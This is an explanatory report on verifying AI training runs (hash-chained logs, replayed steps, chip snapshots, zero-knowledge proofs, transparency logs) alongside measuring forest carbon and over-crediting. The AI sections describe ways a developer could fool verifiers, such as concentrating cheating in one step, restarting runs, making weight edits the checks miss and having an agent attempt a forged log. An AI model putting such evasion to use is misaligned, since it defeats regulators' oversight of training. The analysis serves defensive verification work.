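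Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, built a small tamper-evident ledger for people who buy and sell training data. An auditor recalculates the dataset's root hash, follows the full hash chain, and checks that the first and last commitments match the initial and final models. The tests used a simple classifier and 12 training examples per subject. Xu and colleagues say that their ledger protects the record but does not prove that the computation was correct. The ledger may not fully protect the record either, because the root hash covers the documents' ID numbers rather than their text. Unless each ID is a hash of the text, someone could replace a document, keep its ID and leave the root unchanged.

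Transcripts take up a lot of space. One copy of the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters occupies about 810 gigabytes (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, June 2026). The 1,000 checkpoints in this example would therefore need 810 terabytes, plus room for the optimiser's state, which is usually larger than the weights. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for scientists who check each other's models, lets the trainer discard most of this data. The trainer publishes one Merkle root after each pass through the training data, the verifier chooses the stretches it wants to check, and the trainer deletes the rest. In the paper's tests, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

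### Replaying part of the run

To check the log, a verifier randomly picks some of the 1,000 segments between checkpoints. For each one, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint and the 100 batches that followed. The verifier checks these against the published commitments, reruns the 100 steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If they don't match, the log is false for that segment.

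The chance of catching a cheat is simple to calculate. Let the verifier replay each step with probability p, independently of the others, and suppose that a replay always exposes a false step. Each false step then escapes with probability 1 − p. If the log contains k false steps, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the verifier catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

One is enough to reject the log.

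| False steps (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A verifier who replays 1 percent of the steps has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps, and a better than 99 percent chance if there are 500, even if they are scattered among 100,000 honest ones. If the verifier replays whole segments, the chance depends on the number of false segments instead. Nguyen and colleagues use a version for a fixed number of checks. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier draws k segments, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − s)^k. When 5 percent of the segments are false, 60 draws will find one about 95 percent of the time, however long the run is.

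Random replays are unlikely to catch cheating confined to a single step, which escapes 99 times in 100 when each step has a 1 percent chance of being replayed. A developer could put all its undeclared text into one batch, or secretly train another model and swap in its weights between one step and the next. Weights normally change very little in a step, so a verifier who can see the checkpoints would notice such a swap. It therefore makes sense to replay the steps with the largest weight changes as well as a random sample.

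The formula also fails if the developer can predict or influence the draw. Nguyen and colleagues take their random numbers from something that doesn't exist until after the developer has committed, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. If the verifier makes a fixed number of checks and announces them during the run, the developer can cheat freely after seeing the last one. A developer that can discard a failed log and restart needs about three attempts to get 100 false steps past a 1 percent check, and about 150 attempts for 500. A verifier can close this loophole by counting every abandoned run as a failure, but large training runs often crash for innocent reasons, so the rules would also have to let a developer resume from its last committed checkpoint.

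Another difficulty is that replays rarely match the original run exactly. The sum of several floating-point numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added, and chips may add them in a different order each time, so two runs of the same code gradually diverge. A verifier can accept any result that is close enough, but a cheating developer could then make small changes in many segments. Alternatively, the developer can force the chips to work in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. With tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each large multiplication across several chips, fixing the order reduced the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent.

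Short segments of a training run, repeated from a saved state, match the original closely enough to check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what blockchains and cryptography can do for AI, therefore goes too far when it says that randomness in training makes it infeasible, even in principle, to verify weights against a training procedure. Its claim applies to repeating an entire run under ordinary settings.

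### From proof-of-learning to chip snapshots

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this combination of logging and replay in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. It was meant to help owners prove that a model was theirs, since a thief who copies the finished weights has no checkpoints and should find it difficult to invent a convincing series of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how the verifier checks that the initial weights look random, replays selected stretches of training and accepts any result within a small distance of the logged checkpoint. According to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers later showed that some early schemes accept forged logs that take less computation to produce than honest training.

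Shavit adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. This is harder because a developer that breaks the rules, unlike a thief, has the genuine transcript and can alter it. The developer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit calls a protocol that could withstand such forgery a "proof of training transcript", and left finding a provably secure one as an open problem.

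To make forgery harder, the proposal adds evidence the developer does not write. Firmware on each AI chip would interrupt the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and save a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and check the chips for physical tampering. For every hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to exactly those weights. There are so many possible sets of weights that a false transcript is very unlikely to produce the same ones by chance.

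Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, and each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. Shavit calculates that to have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP. For a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, they would have to examine only 60, because larger runs use more chips and so leave more evidence. Both figures are for runs that reach at least twice the limit. A team of 232 inspectors might be enough to enforce the 10^25 limit on ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

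Committing to the data and settings before the run also helps, because a developer cannot prepare a false transcript that ends at a snapshot nobody has taken yet. This works for ordinary training on a fixed collection of text, but less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training. Shavit suggests protecting trade secrets by running the replays on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have approved and that has no outside connection.

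These ideas would need new firmware, and the proposal does not cover every chip. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. AI chips can also run climate models and other scientific software, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor.

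### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, perform the replays on the developer's own chips while training is under way, so the verifier needs hardly any computing power. They released the system in September 2026 to help machine-learning researchers trust each other's results. A recording program works alongside the training software and repeats the same procedure at every step:

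1. The program records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch.
2. The training software performs the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. The program derives a random number from a hash of these records. In 1 percent of cases, this tells it to replay the step with a sealed copy of the training code that the developer declared at the outset, and to compare the results.
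4. The program signs the entry and adds it to a hash chain.

The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so nobody can replace the model in between. The signing key also changes at every step, and the program discards the old one, so someone who steals the current key can't use it to rewrite earlier entries.

The program calculates a few weighted sums of the numbers in each row of a weight matrix, using fixed random coefficients, and hashes the sums, because recording every weight at every step would take far too long. If it calculates 20 sums for a row, a change must alter at least 21 numbers in that row to leave all the sums the same. For the training text, the program stores a hash of every short run of words. A verifier can then look up whether a passage was in the data, and can also confirm that one was not, which earlier statistical methods could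 not do reliably.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the largest model split between two H100s, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. With 1 percent of the steps replayed, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or substitute enough text to corrupt a model, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. But the false text was spread evenly through the run, which is the easiest case for random checks. The leading models are hundreds of times larger and train on tens of thousands of chips, so the overhead at that scale still has to be extrapolated.

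The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is also weaker than 1 − (1 − p)^k in one respect. The formula applies when someone trains on undeclared text, because this normally changes the optimiser's state, which a replay compares in full. But someone could edit the weights directly, leave the optimiser's state alone and choose a change that the weighted sums miss. Beyond the sums, a replay compares only one randomly chosen weight, so if the edit altered 21 weights out of 2 billion, that comparison would find it about once in 100 million replays. An edit that small might not matter. When Liu and Sharma used optimisation to search for harmful changes that the sums would miss, the system detected every one they report, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it would detect attacks they didn't try.

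A more serious weakness is that the recording program runs on machines the developer controls. Liu and Sharma hide its keys and logic with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that someone watching it run should be unable to extract its secrets. They assume that the developer can't forge, copy or modify this program without breaking the log. They gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false log that would pass, and it failed. But a well-funded company would have months, and Liu and Sharma did not commission a full professional security audit. White-box designs also have a poor record. Cryptographers broke the best-known early one, published in 2002, within about two years.

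The verifier also needs the model's finished weights. The system therefore suits researchers who release their weights, but the public couldn't use it to check models offered only through an online service, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable ones. The EU's AI Office might be able to check those models, since its powers of access can include weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a hidden program. It lets a verifier confirm that a computation produced a given result without seeing the private inputs. A developer could in principle prove that the data, code and initial weights it had committed to produced the finished weights, without disclosing any of them. Falsifying even one step would then require breaking the cryptography.

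The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. One existing system surveyed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a single input, with no training involved. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which saves computation by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 17 to 31 seconds per step for the same method. For complete training runs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that current techniques would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training, which would be $50 trillion for a $100 million run.

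These systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips run, because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. A proof of the exact computation therefore doesn't establish that the chips carried out the rounded one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose avoiding both problems by proving only small samples of the chips' actual arithmetic. During training, the developer would publish Merkle roots of intermediate results from every layer of the model. An auditor would later pick a step and some entries in its large matrix multiplications, and the developer would repeat the step on its own chips and prove that those entries were correct. By the same reasoning as for replaying steps, if at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing every error when checking 4,605 of them is about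 0.99^4605, or roughly 1 in 10^20.

A developer could still publish consistent commitments to computations that its cluster never performed. The design therefore has an auditor attach its own devices to the cables between machines to record hashes of the passing data. Like Shavit's chip snapshots, these hashes give the verifier some evidence from outside the developer's own log. The proofs could also carry a running total of the operations used and become invalid if the total passed a declared limit, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

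Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a training run like the one for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and that a usable prototype would take about three years. They have not built the system and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights at each step, for a model with even a million parameters. The design also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each word. Many of the most advanced models rely on at least one of these. For now, replaying sampled steps is the only one of these methods that developers could try on a full training run, and it requires them to trust either a neutral cluster or a recording program.

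### AI bills of materials

When nobody can repeat a computation, a third party can run or watch it and then vouch for the record. AI bills of materials work this way. They extend the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and helps customers check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The AI version lists a model's datasets, base model, settings, software and test results in a standard format. Some of this overlaps with the documentation the EU requires, and the makers of SPDX, one of the main formats, have added fields for the AI Act.

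Most model documentation today is self-reported by developers. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that automatically produces a signed list of a training run's inputs and outputs. A customer uploads data, a model and settings through a restricted interface, and the platform trains the model, hashes every input and output, and signs the result. In tests it detected every unauthorised change to these files and added almost nothing to the training time. To prevent tampering by customers, the platform does not let them run their own code and offers only a few approved routines for classification or for predicting numbers from tables and images.

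A leading developer could hardly work under these restrictions, because its training code is one of its main trade secrets and changes constantly. Companies such as Google also own the data centres where they train, so they would be signing their own lists. The approach is more promising for companies that fine-tune someone else's model on rented chips, because the cloud provider can sign the list. However, the provider will want to keep the customer's business, like an auditor paid by the carbon project it audits.

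### Omitted data, steps and runs

A log can be unaltered and accurate but still leave things out. Within a run, the chain of checkpoints makes this difficult, because each segment has to begin with the previous segment's final weights. Gaps are more likely at either end. A developer might train a model in secret for two months, then open a log and declare the result to be its initial weights. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a published formula generates from a short number, so that anyone can reproduce them. This doesn't work for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model, so a fine-tuning log would have to point to the log of that model.

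After the log closes, the developer can continue training and release different weights. If it publishes the weights, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the last commitment. Users of an online service never see the weights, so they have to rely on an inspector. New York's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's compute, so a log that ends too early could make a regulated model look exempt.

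A log of training runs can't show that the developer did no others. Shavit suggests that responsible companies could start publishing hashed transcripts now, but acknowledges that this wouldn't prove they hadn't trained undisclosed models. Ruling out undisclosed training requires someone to know how many chips a company has and account for how each one was used over time.

### Blockchain or transparency log

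Several of these proposals involve a public ledger. Xu and colleagues suggest anchoring a run's final hashes on a blockchain, and Nguyen and colleagues publish their Merkle roots on one designed for scientific records. But Allen and colleagues call it a common misconception in the field that such records make AI trustworthy, and say that a blockchain record of a model's provenance does not prove that provenance. Even a perfect record of the data would not show how the model behaves, and there is no generally effective way to find a hidden backdoor by examining the weights. Allen and colleagues add that existing blockchain projects for AI seem to keep the datasets and checkpoints off the blockchain, often where users can't access them.

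The alternative is a transparency log, the kind of append-only database with published roots that Verra could run for carbon credits. The web already depends on a large system of these logs, called Certificate Transparency. A browser confirms that a bank's website is genuine by checking a certificate issued by one of many certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites, and weeks passed before the public found out. Authorities now submit certificates to public logs run by companies such as Google and Cloudflare, and receive a signed receipt for each one. Since 2018 Google's Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack receipts. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, as Google did in 2015 when it found some that Symantec had issued for its sites.

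None of this uses a blockchain, and most training records don't need one. Each developer records only its own runs, so there are no competing transfers for a consensus rule to settle. As with a registry's log, outsiders can compare roots to catch an operator that shows them different versions of the log. For further assurance, the operator can post each day's root on an existing blockchain for very little money. A blockchain also supplies unpredictable numbers for choosing which segments to replay, but so do public randomness services.

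A jointly held ledger makes more sense between governments, as it does for carbon credits. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, neither would want the other to operate the only log.

Certificate Transparency works well mainly because of how browsers and website owners use its logs, not because of its data structure. Browsers refuse certificates that are not in a log, so certificate authorities have to submit them. A law could similarly forbid a company to offer an AI model unless the hash of its weights appeared in a log, although this would not reach models used only internally. Website owners can recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they requested. Hardly anyone outside an AI developer could spot a wrong entry in a log of its training run. A publisher could search for its own books if the log included hashes of short passages, as Liu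 and Sharma's does, but nobody could similarly notice a false figure for compute.

### Signatures that have to last

Regulators and courts may need a training record many years after the run, and the cryptography protecting it may have failed by then. Most digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first cryptography standards designed to withstand quantum computers, including two for signatures.

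If someone learns to forge a signature scheme, every signature made with it, old or new, becomes much weaker evidence. A forger could write a training log in 2030, date it 2026 and forge the developer's signature on it. Changing keys at every step, as Training Witnesses does, protects against key theft but not against this kind of forgery.

Depositing copies of a log's root with several outsiders is safer than relying on signatures alone. If a regulator, an auditor and a newspaper all saved the root in 2026, a forger would have to break the hash function as well as the signature to produce a different log with the same root. Developers that start logging now should sign with one of the newer standards, and those with older logs should have the roots signed again under a new scheme while the old signatures are still credible.

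A weak hash function would be harder to deal with. The developer would have to hash the original data, code and checkpoints again with a stronger function before anyone could forge the old hashes, and an outsider would have to confirm that both sets of hashes came from the same files. Both steps require the original files, so a developer that had deleted its checkpoints to save hundreds of terabytes could not renew the record.

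## Satellite and field measurement of forest carbon

Hashes can protect a figure only after someone has produced it. Producing the figure for a forest credit begins with a field crew measuring trees and ends with subtracting the measured emissions from the baseline. Most of the false credits researchers have found came from poor baselines rather than poor measurements.

### From trees to a carbon map

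To find out how much carbon a tree contains, somebody has to fell it, dry it, weigh it and burn samples in a laboratory. The MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *Carbon Credits and Credibility*, a white paper produced with IBM and the bank BBVA, describes such direct measurement as slow, expensive and destructive. Researchers have therefore done it for a few thousand trees and fitted equations to the results. These allometric equations predict a tree's mass from things a crew can measure while it stands. Jérôme Chave and colleagues published a widely used one for tropical trees in 2014:

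biomass in kg = 0.0673 × (wood density × diameter² × height)^0.976

Density is in grams per cubic centimetre, diameter in centimetres and height in metres. A tree 40 centimetres across and 25 metres tall, with a wood density of 0.6, has a dry mass above ground of about 1,270 kg. Slightly under half of that is carbon, and each tonne of carbon becomes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when the wood burns or rots. Felling the tree would therefore eventually release about 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A crew that reads every diameter 10 percent too high will overstate the biomass by about 20 percent.

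The equation's estimate for a single tree is often wrong by a third or more. Across a plot with hundreds of trees, these errors mostly cancel unless the local species differ systematically from those researchers felled to derive the equation. Roots add uncertainty because developers usually assume that their weight is a fixed fraction of the tree's weight above ground. Crews can visit only a small part of a large forest, so the estimated average depends on where they place the plots.

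Lidar extends the plot measurements over a larger area. An aircraft fires laser pulses at the forest, and the return times give the height of the canopy and the ground beneath it. NASA's GEDI instrument does the same from the International Space Station, but only for separate spots about 25 metres across. Lidar measures height and structure rather than mass, so analysts fly it over the sample plots and fit a model that estimates mass from the lidar measurements. A second model links the lidar results to satellite images, which cover every hectare. The Landsat satellites, for example, record the tropics in pixels 30 metres wide.

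Every model adds error. *Remote Sensing* (Ament, Fesenmyer and Yeo, 2025), a guide for credit buyers from The Nature Conservancy, gives the example of a map that predicts 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 80. That range is equivalent to 73 to 660 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. Averaging over thousands of pixels narrows the range, but by less than it would if the errors were independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong in the same direction. Many maps also underestimate the carbon in the densest forests, where the images hardly change as the trees get heavier.

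### From a map to an area of loss

A project developer can estimate carbon loss by estimating the forest's total carbon stock twice and taking the difference, or by multiplying the area cleared by the carbon in each hectare. Avoided-deforestation (REDD+) projects usually use the second method, so they need to know the area cleared, which satellites measure better than biomass. Software compares images from different dates and labels each pixel as forest or cleared land. It can miss clearing, for instance under persistent cloud, and it can mark standing forest as cleared.

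These mistakes affect comparisons in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose the software detects a share R_d of the true clearing and wrongly marks a share R_f of the remaining forest. In an area of A hectares, of which farmers cleared D, the map will show R_d × D + R_f × (A − D) hectares of loss. For two areas of the same size, the terms containing A cancel when one map total is subtracted from the other:

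measured difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f)

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, applied this formula to Global Forest Change, a free worldwide map of forest loss. The map's makers report an R_d of 0.83 and an R_f of 0.002 for wet tropical forests, so the map shows about 83 percent of the true difference there. In the drier parts of sub-Saharan Africa, another team's field data gave 0.19 and 0.08, so the map would show only 11 percent. A project there that had stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped a ninth of it.

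The map's makers warn users not to calculate areas by counting its pixels. It is better to pick random points, have people inspect each one in detailed images, and use the results to correct the map. This still doesn't account for degradation, such as selective logging or gathering firewood, which removes carbon while the pixel still counts as forest.

### When the measurements are right and the credits are wrong

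Suppose a project protects 20,000 hectares of remote forest. Satellite maps correctly show that farmers cleared 60 hectares in a year, and the plots correctly show that each hectare held 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The developer bases its forecast on a reference area beside a road, where farmers had been clearing 1.5 percent of the forest each year. Equally remote forest elsewhere in the country lost 0.5 percent in the year of the project.

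| | Baseline from the roadside area | Baseline from the remote forest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clearing | 300 ha | 100 ha |
| Measured clearing | 60 ha | 60 ha |
| Clearing avoided | 240 ha | 40 ha |
| Credits before deductions | 96,000 | 16,000 |

The roadside baseline produces six times as many credits from the same measurements. Measurement errors would change the total much less. If the map had missed a tenth of the clearing, the developer's total would be about 2,700 credits too high. If the plots had overstated the carbon by 20 percent, the correct total would be 80,000 credits.

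The comparison with remote forest is also imprecise, because it subtracts two numbers of similar size. A 10 percent error in each could put the avoided clearing anywhere between 24 and 56 hectares. An outside researcher can therefore show with some confidence that 96,000 is too many, but can't be as confident that 16,000 is right.

A carbon saving is "additional" if it would not have happened without the project. Under the older methodologies, project developers chose their own reference area and forecasting model, within limits, and typically kept the resulting baseline for ten years.

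### The studies of over-crediting

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, tested such baselines against what later happened in comparable forests. They used the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for each project by combining several areas without projects. If, for example, a blend of 70 percent of area A and 30 percent of area B reproduces the project site's past deforestation, the same blend should indicate what would have happened there later without the project. They checked the blends against the years just before each project began and discarded sites where the match was poor.

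That left 26 sites in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. Only six showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls, and none of these was in Africa. Eighteen of the projects had published enough data to calculate their credits. Their developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, but comparison with the controls supported 5.5 million, or about 6 percent. By November 2021, buyers had used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset emissions.

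Mitchard and colleagues argued that the journal *Science*, which had published the final version, should retract it or require heavy revision. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a company that maps forests by satellite, and one was on an advisory group for Verra's carbon standard. They criticised both the map and the controls. For one project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. The list of matching variables omitted distance to roads, one of the best predictors of clearing. When they applied stricter tests of how well the controls tracked the projects before the projects began, 24 of 30 sites failed. Small changes in the method also altered the results. Removing one filter changed the result for a Colombian project from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

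Mitchard and colleagues also found arithmetic mistakes. West and colleagues had compared their estimates with the credits that developers forecast, not the smaller number that Verra issued, and had used the wrong baseline totals when converting hectares to tonnes. Mitchard and colleagues calculated that fixing both mistakes would raise the supported share of credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent. Their criticisms are a good reason to distrust the result for any single project. Better evidence about the sample as a whole had to come from studies that used different maps and chose controls differently.

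*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, published in *Science* in October 2025, applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19 percent of the projects met their reported targets, and comparison with the controls supported 13.2 percent of tradable credits. Results were better in Brazil and Africa than elsewhere, which differs from the earlier finding for Africa.

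*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. In 36 projects, farmers cleared less forest than in the controls, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The typical project claimed about four times the reduction that the evidence supported. Across all projects, the ratio of claimed to supported reductions was 10.7 (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), because some of the largest issuers exaggerated most. Without the nine largest, the ratio fell to about 4. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had received too few credits.

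Swinfield and colleagues also tested the argument that free global maps miss clearing that developers' own maps detect. Within 36 project areas, a European Union map showed more forest loss than the developers' documents did, with a median of 0.26 percent a year against 0.17 percent. When they counted only lasting clearing, the two sources no longer differed significantly. They could not repeat the test in the reference areas because developers had not reported deforestation rates there.

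Another objection is that developers may choose forests facing threats that no map shows, such as a planned road. The matched control forests would then face less danger than the project forests, and researchers would underestimate what the projects achieved. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to justify the credits. According to the University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets*, it would have to be implausibly strong for many of the projects.

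These studies are not fully independent. West and Guizar-Coutiño co-authored the 2026 synthesis, which draws on two evaluations by each of them, and several evaluations use the same map. Still, pixel matching and synthetic controls are prone to different errors, and studies using either method find large over-crediting. The earlier conclusion that most projects did nothing has held up less well. Most seem to have protected some forest but sold far more credits than that protection justified.

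Other kinds of project have similar problems. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon et al., 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects with 51 studies of similar activities that earned no credits. The projects' credits covered nearly a billion tonnes, a fifth of all credits issued up to then. Less than 16 percent of those credits represented real reductions. The share was 68 percent for destroying the gas HFC-23, 25 percent for avoided deforestation, 16 percent for destroying the industrial gas SF6 and 11 percent for cookstoves. Wind power and improved forest management showed no statistically significant reductions. *Carbon credit markets integrity challenges and emergent responses*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, reports that tree planting and soil projects, which remove carbon from the air,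 also overestimate what they store.

Researchers' estimates of the real share of credited avoided deforestation range from about 6 to 25 percent, all far below the amount auditors had approved.

### Where the excess came from

Project 958 in Peru shows how a developer can follow the rules and still choose a poor comparison. Its reference area lay just outside the project boundary, but Swinfield and colleagues found that reaching the nearest healthcare took an average of 25.5 hours from the project and only 13.8 hours from the reference area. Forest covered 95 percent of the project at the start and 78 percent of the reference area. The reference area was easier for farmers and loggers to work in, whether or not anyone protected the project's forest.

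Only 17 of the 44 projects had published maps of their reference areas. Those reference areas lost a median of 0.69 percent of their forest a year while the projects ran, compared with 0.41 percent in matched controls, but the difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Swinfield and colleagues then replaced the developers' inputs one at a time and attributed about 57 percent of the excess to the choice of reference area and about 78 percent to the forecasting models. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the developers' maps seemed to detect less clearing in the reference areas, which lowered the baselines. The split is uncertain because the researchers had to infer the effect of the maps and attributed whatever remained to the models.

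Forecasts can be too high without dishonesty. West and colleagues suggest that some developers extrapolated from years of alarming deforestation, and that baselines fixed for a decade could not reflect later changes in the economy. But developers could also choose among several approved methodologies, and they earned more from a higher baseline. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, another approved methodology or different settings in the same one could have given a more credible estimate.

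### Displaced clearing

A project can save its own trees and still achieve little if farmers clear land nearby instead, a problem known as leakage. In the example above, if the project saved 40 hectares but farmers cleared another 15 nearby as a result, the net saving would be 25 hectares, or 10,000 credits. Satellites can detect local leakage if the developer monitors a belt of forest around the project. They are much less useful when protecting land reduces the supply of beef or timber and a landowner in another country clears forest to meet the demand. Somebody then has to estimate how much production the project prevented and where that production moved.

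Leakage can also bias the comparison used to check a project. If displaced farmers clear trees in a control area, its losses rise and the project looks more successful than it was. Some researchers exclude controls close to the project, but Swinfield and colleagues doubt that distance alone is enough, because markets can spread the effect over long distances.

### Baselines for whole regions

Verra responded by publishing a methodology called VM0048 on 27 November 2023. Under it, Verra sets the baselines, according to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. Independent data providers measure average annual deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years. A risk map then determines each forest's share of that average. For example, if a province has been losing 10,000 hectares a year, a remote project might receive a baseline of 100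 hectares a year, while a project beside a new road might receive 600.

Developers can therefore no longer pick a convenient reference area, and the companies that measure deforestation do not earn more when the baseline is higher. ART-TREES, a standard for crediting entire jurisdictions, also uses the average of the previous five years. Cabiyo and Field (2025) regard this as a clear improvement in *Embracing imperfection*, though Cabiyo works for Carbon Direct, which stands to gain from a healthier offset market.

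The baseline is still a forecast. Swinfield and colleagues cite evidence that actual deforestation in regions without such schemes has differed from this type of forecast by as much as 100 percent. If the errors were random, they would roughly balance out over many regions, but they will not if governments tend to join when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, perhaps because a new law is about to take effect. The risk map used within a region is also a model, and an error in it could favour some projects over others.

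### Controls matched after the fact

A registry could avoid forecasting by measuring similar unprotected forests over the same period as the project. Guy Pinjuv, then at the carbon technology company Pachama, explained the appeal in Trellis' *4 ways carbon crediting is improving*: "You don't have to predict the future. You can just watch it." If the price of palm oil collapses, farmers will clear less of those unprotected forests too, and the baseline will fall. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* gives the example of a project registered in 2012 with a baseline fitted to the previous decade. Nothing in that decade would have led a forecaster to expect that fire would cause 42 percent of the world's tree-cover loss by 2025.

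Registries have begun to use matched controls for tree planting and improved forest management, but not for avoided deforestation. With matched controls, developers can't know in advance how many credits they will earn, which makes it harder to borrow money, and existing projects would probably lose most of their credits. West and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately damage the control forest to make a project look better, and that a project lasting decades may run out of comparable forest. Using matched controls need not delay payment, because registries already wait for measurements from the project before they issue credits.

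Cabiyo and Field propose sharing the remaining risk. Registries already hold back credits in case a forest burns, and they could hold back more in case a better method later shows that the calculation was wrong. They would release these extra credits to the developer as the uncertainty shrinks. This would work for genuine uncertainty, but a reserve of 10 or 20 percent would not cover the error from a baseline several times too high. Cabiyo and Field accept that registries would have to remove such bias first.

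### The Cambridge PACT design

The Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne (PACT), which researchers at the University of Cambridge designed, combines satellite measurement, matched controls and a blockchain registry. Jaffer, Dales and colleagues (2024), in *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets*, summarise its calculation as

PACT credits = (A − L) × eP

where A is the additional carbon saved inside the project, L is leakage, and eP is a discount for carbon that may escape later.

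To find A, software samples tens of thousands of pixels from the project and pairs each with an unprotected pixel in the same country and ecosystem type, with similar elevation, slope, distance from settlements and land-use history. After some years, it compares how many pixels in each group have lost their trees and converts the difference to carbon with a biomass map. It repeats the procedure in a belt around the project to find L. The discount eP comes from a cautious schedule of when the saved carbon might return to the air, for instance through fire. The operators can revise this schedule each year.

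Adjusting for additionality, leakage and permanence can greatly reduce the carbon a credit represents. Jaffer and colleagues list an African rainforest project that sold credits for £5.80 each. After additionality and leakage, 0.23 of each credit was left, and the permanence factor was 0.35, so one credit represented about 0.08 of a permanent tonne. A buyer would need about 12 credits, costing about £72, to offset a tonne. An Ecuadorian rainforest project scored zero for additionality, so no number of its credits would offset a tonne.

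The software publishes its satellite data, matched controls and release schedules on a public file network. When it issues credits as tokens on the Tezos blockchain, it records hashes of the program, its inputs and its results. Anyone can then download the same files, rerun the program and compare the results. A run takes up to a day for a large project. This does more to solve the oracle problem than Toucan's tokens did, because outsiders can recalculate the number of credits as well as trace their owners. Rerunning the program is also close to replaying a training step from a committed checkpoint.

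Rerunning the program can't show whether the matched pixels were a fair comparison. If the program overlooks a planned road, everyone who runs it will get the same wrong answer. A single operator also evaluates the projects and issues the tokens in this design, although Jaffer and colleagues suggest that several evaluators could publish competing estimates for the same project. By 2024 they had built only a prototype, with funding from the Tezos Foundation. Publishing the data and code makes the calculation checkable, and would do so even if a registry kept its credits in an ordinary database.

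### Checking without permission

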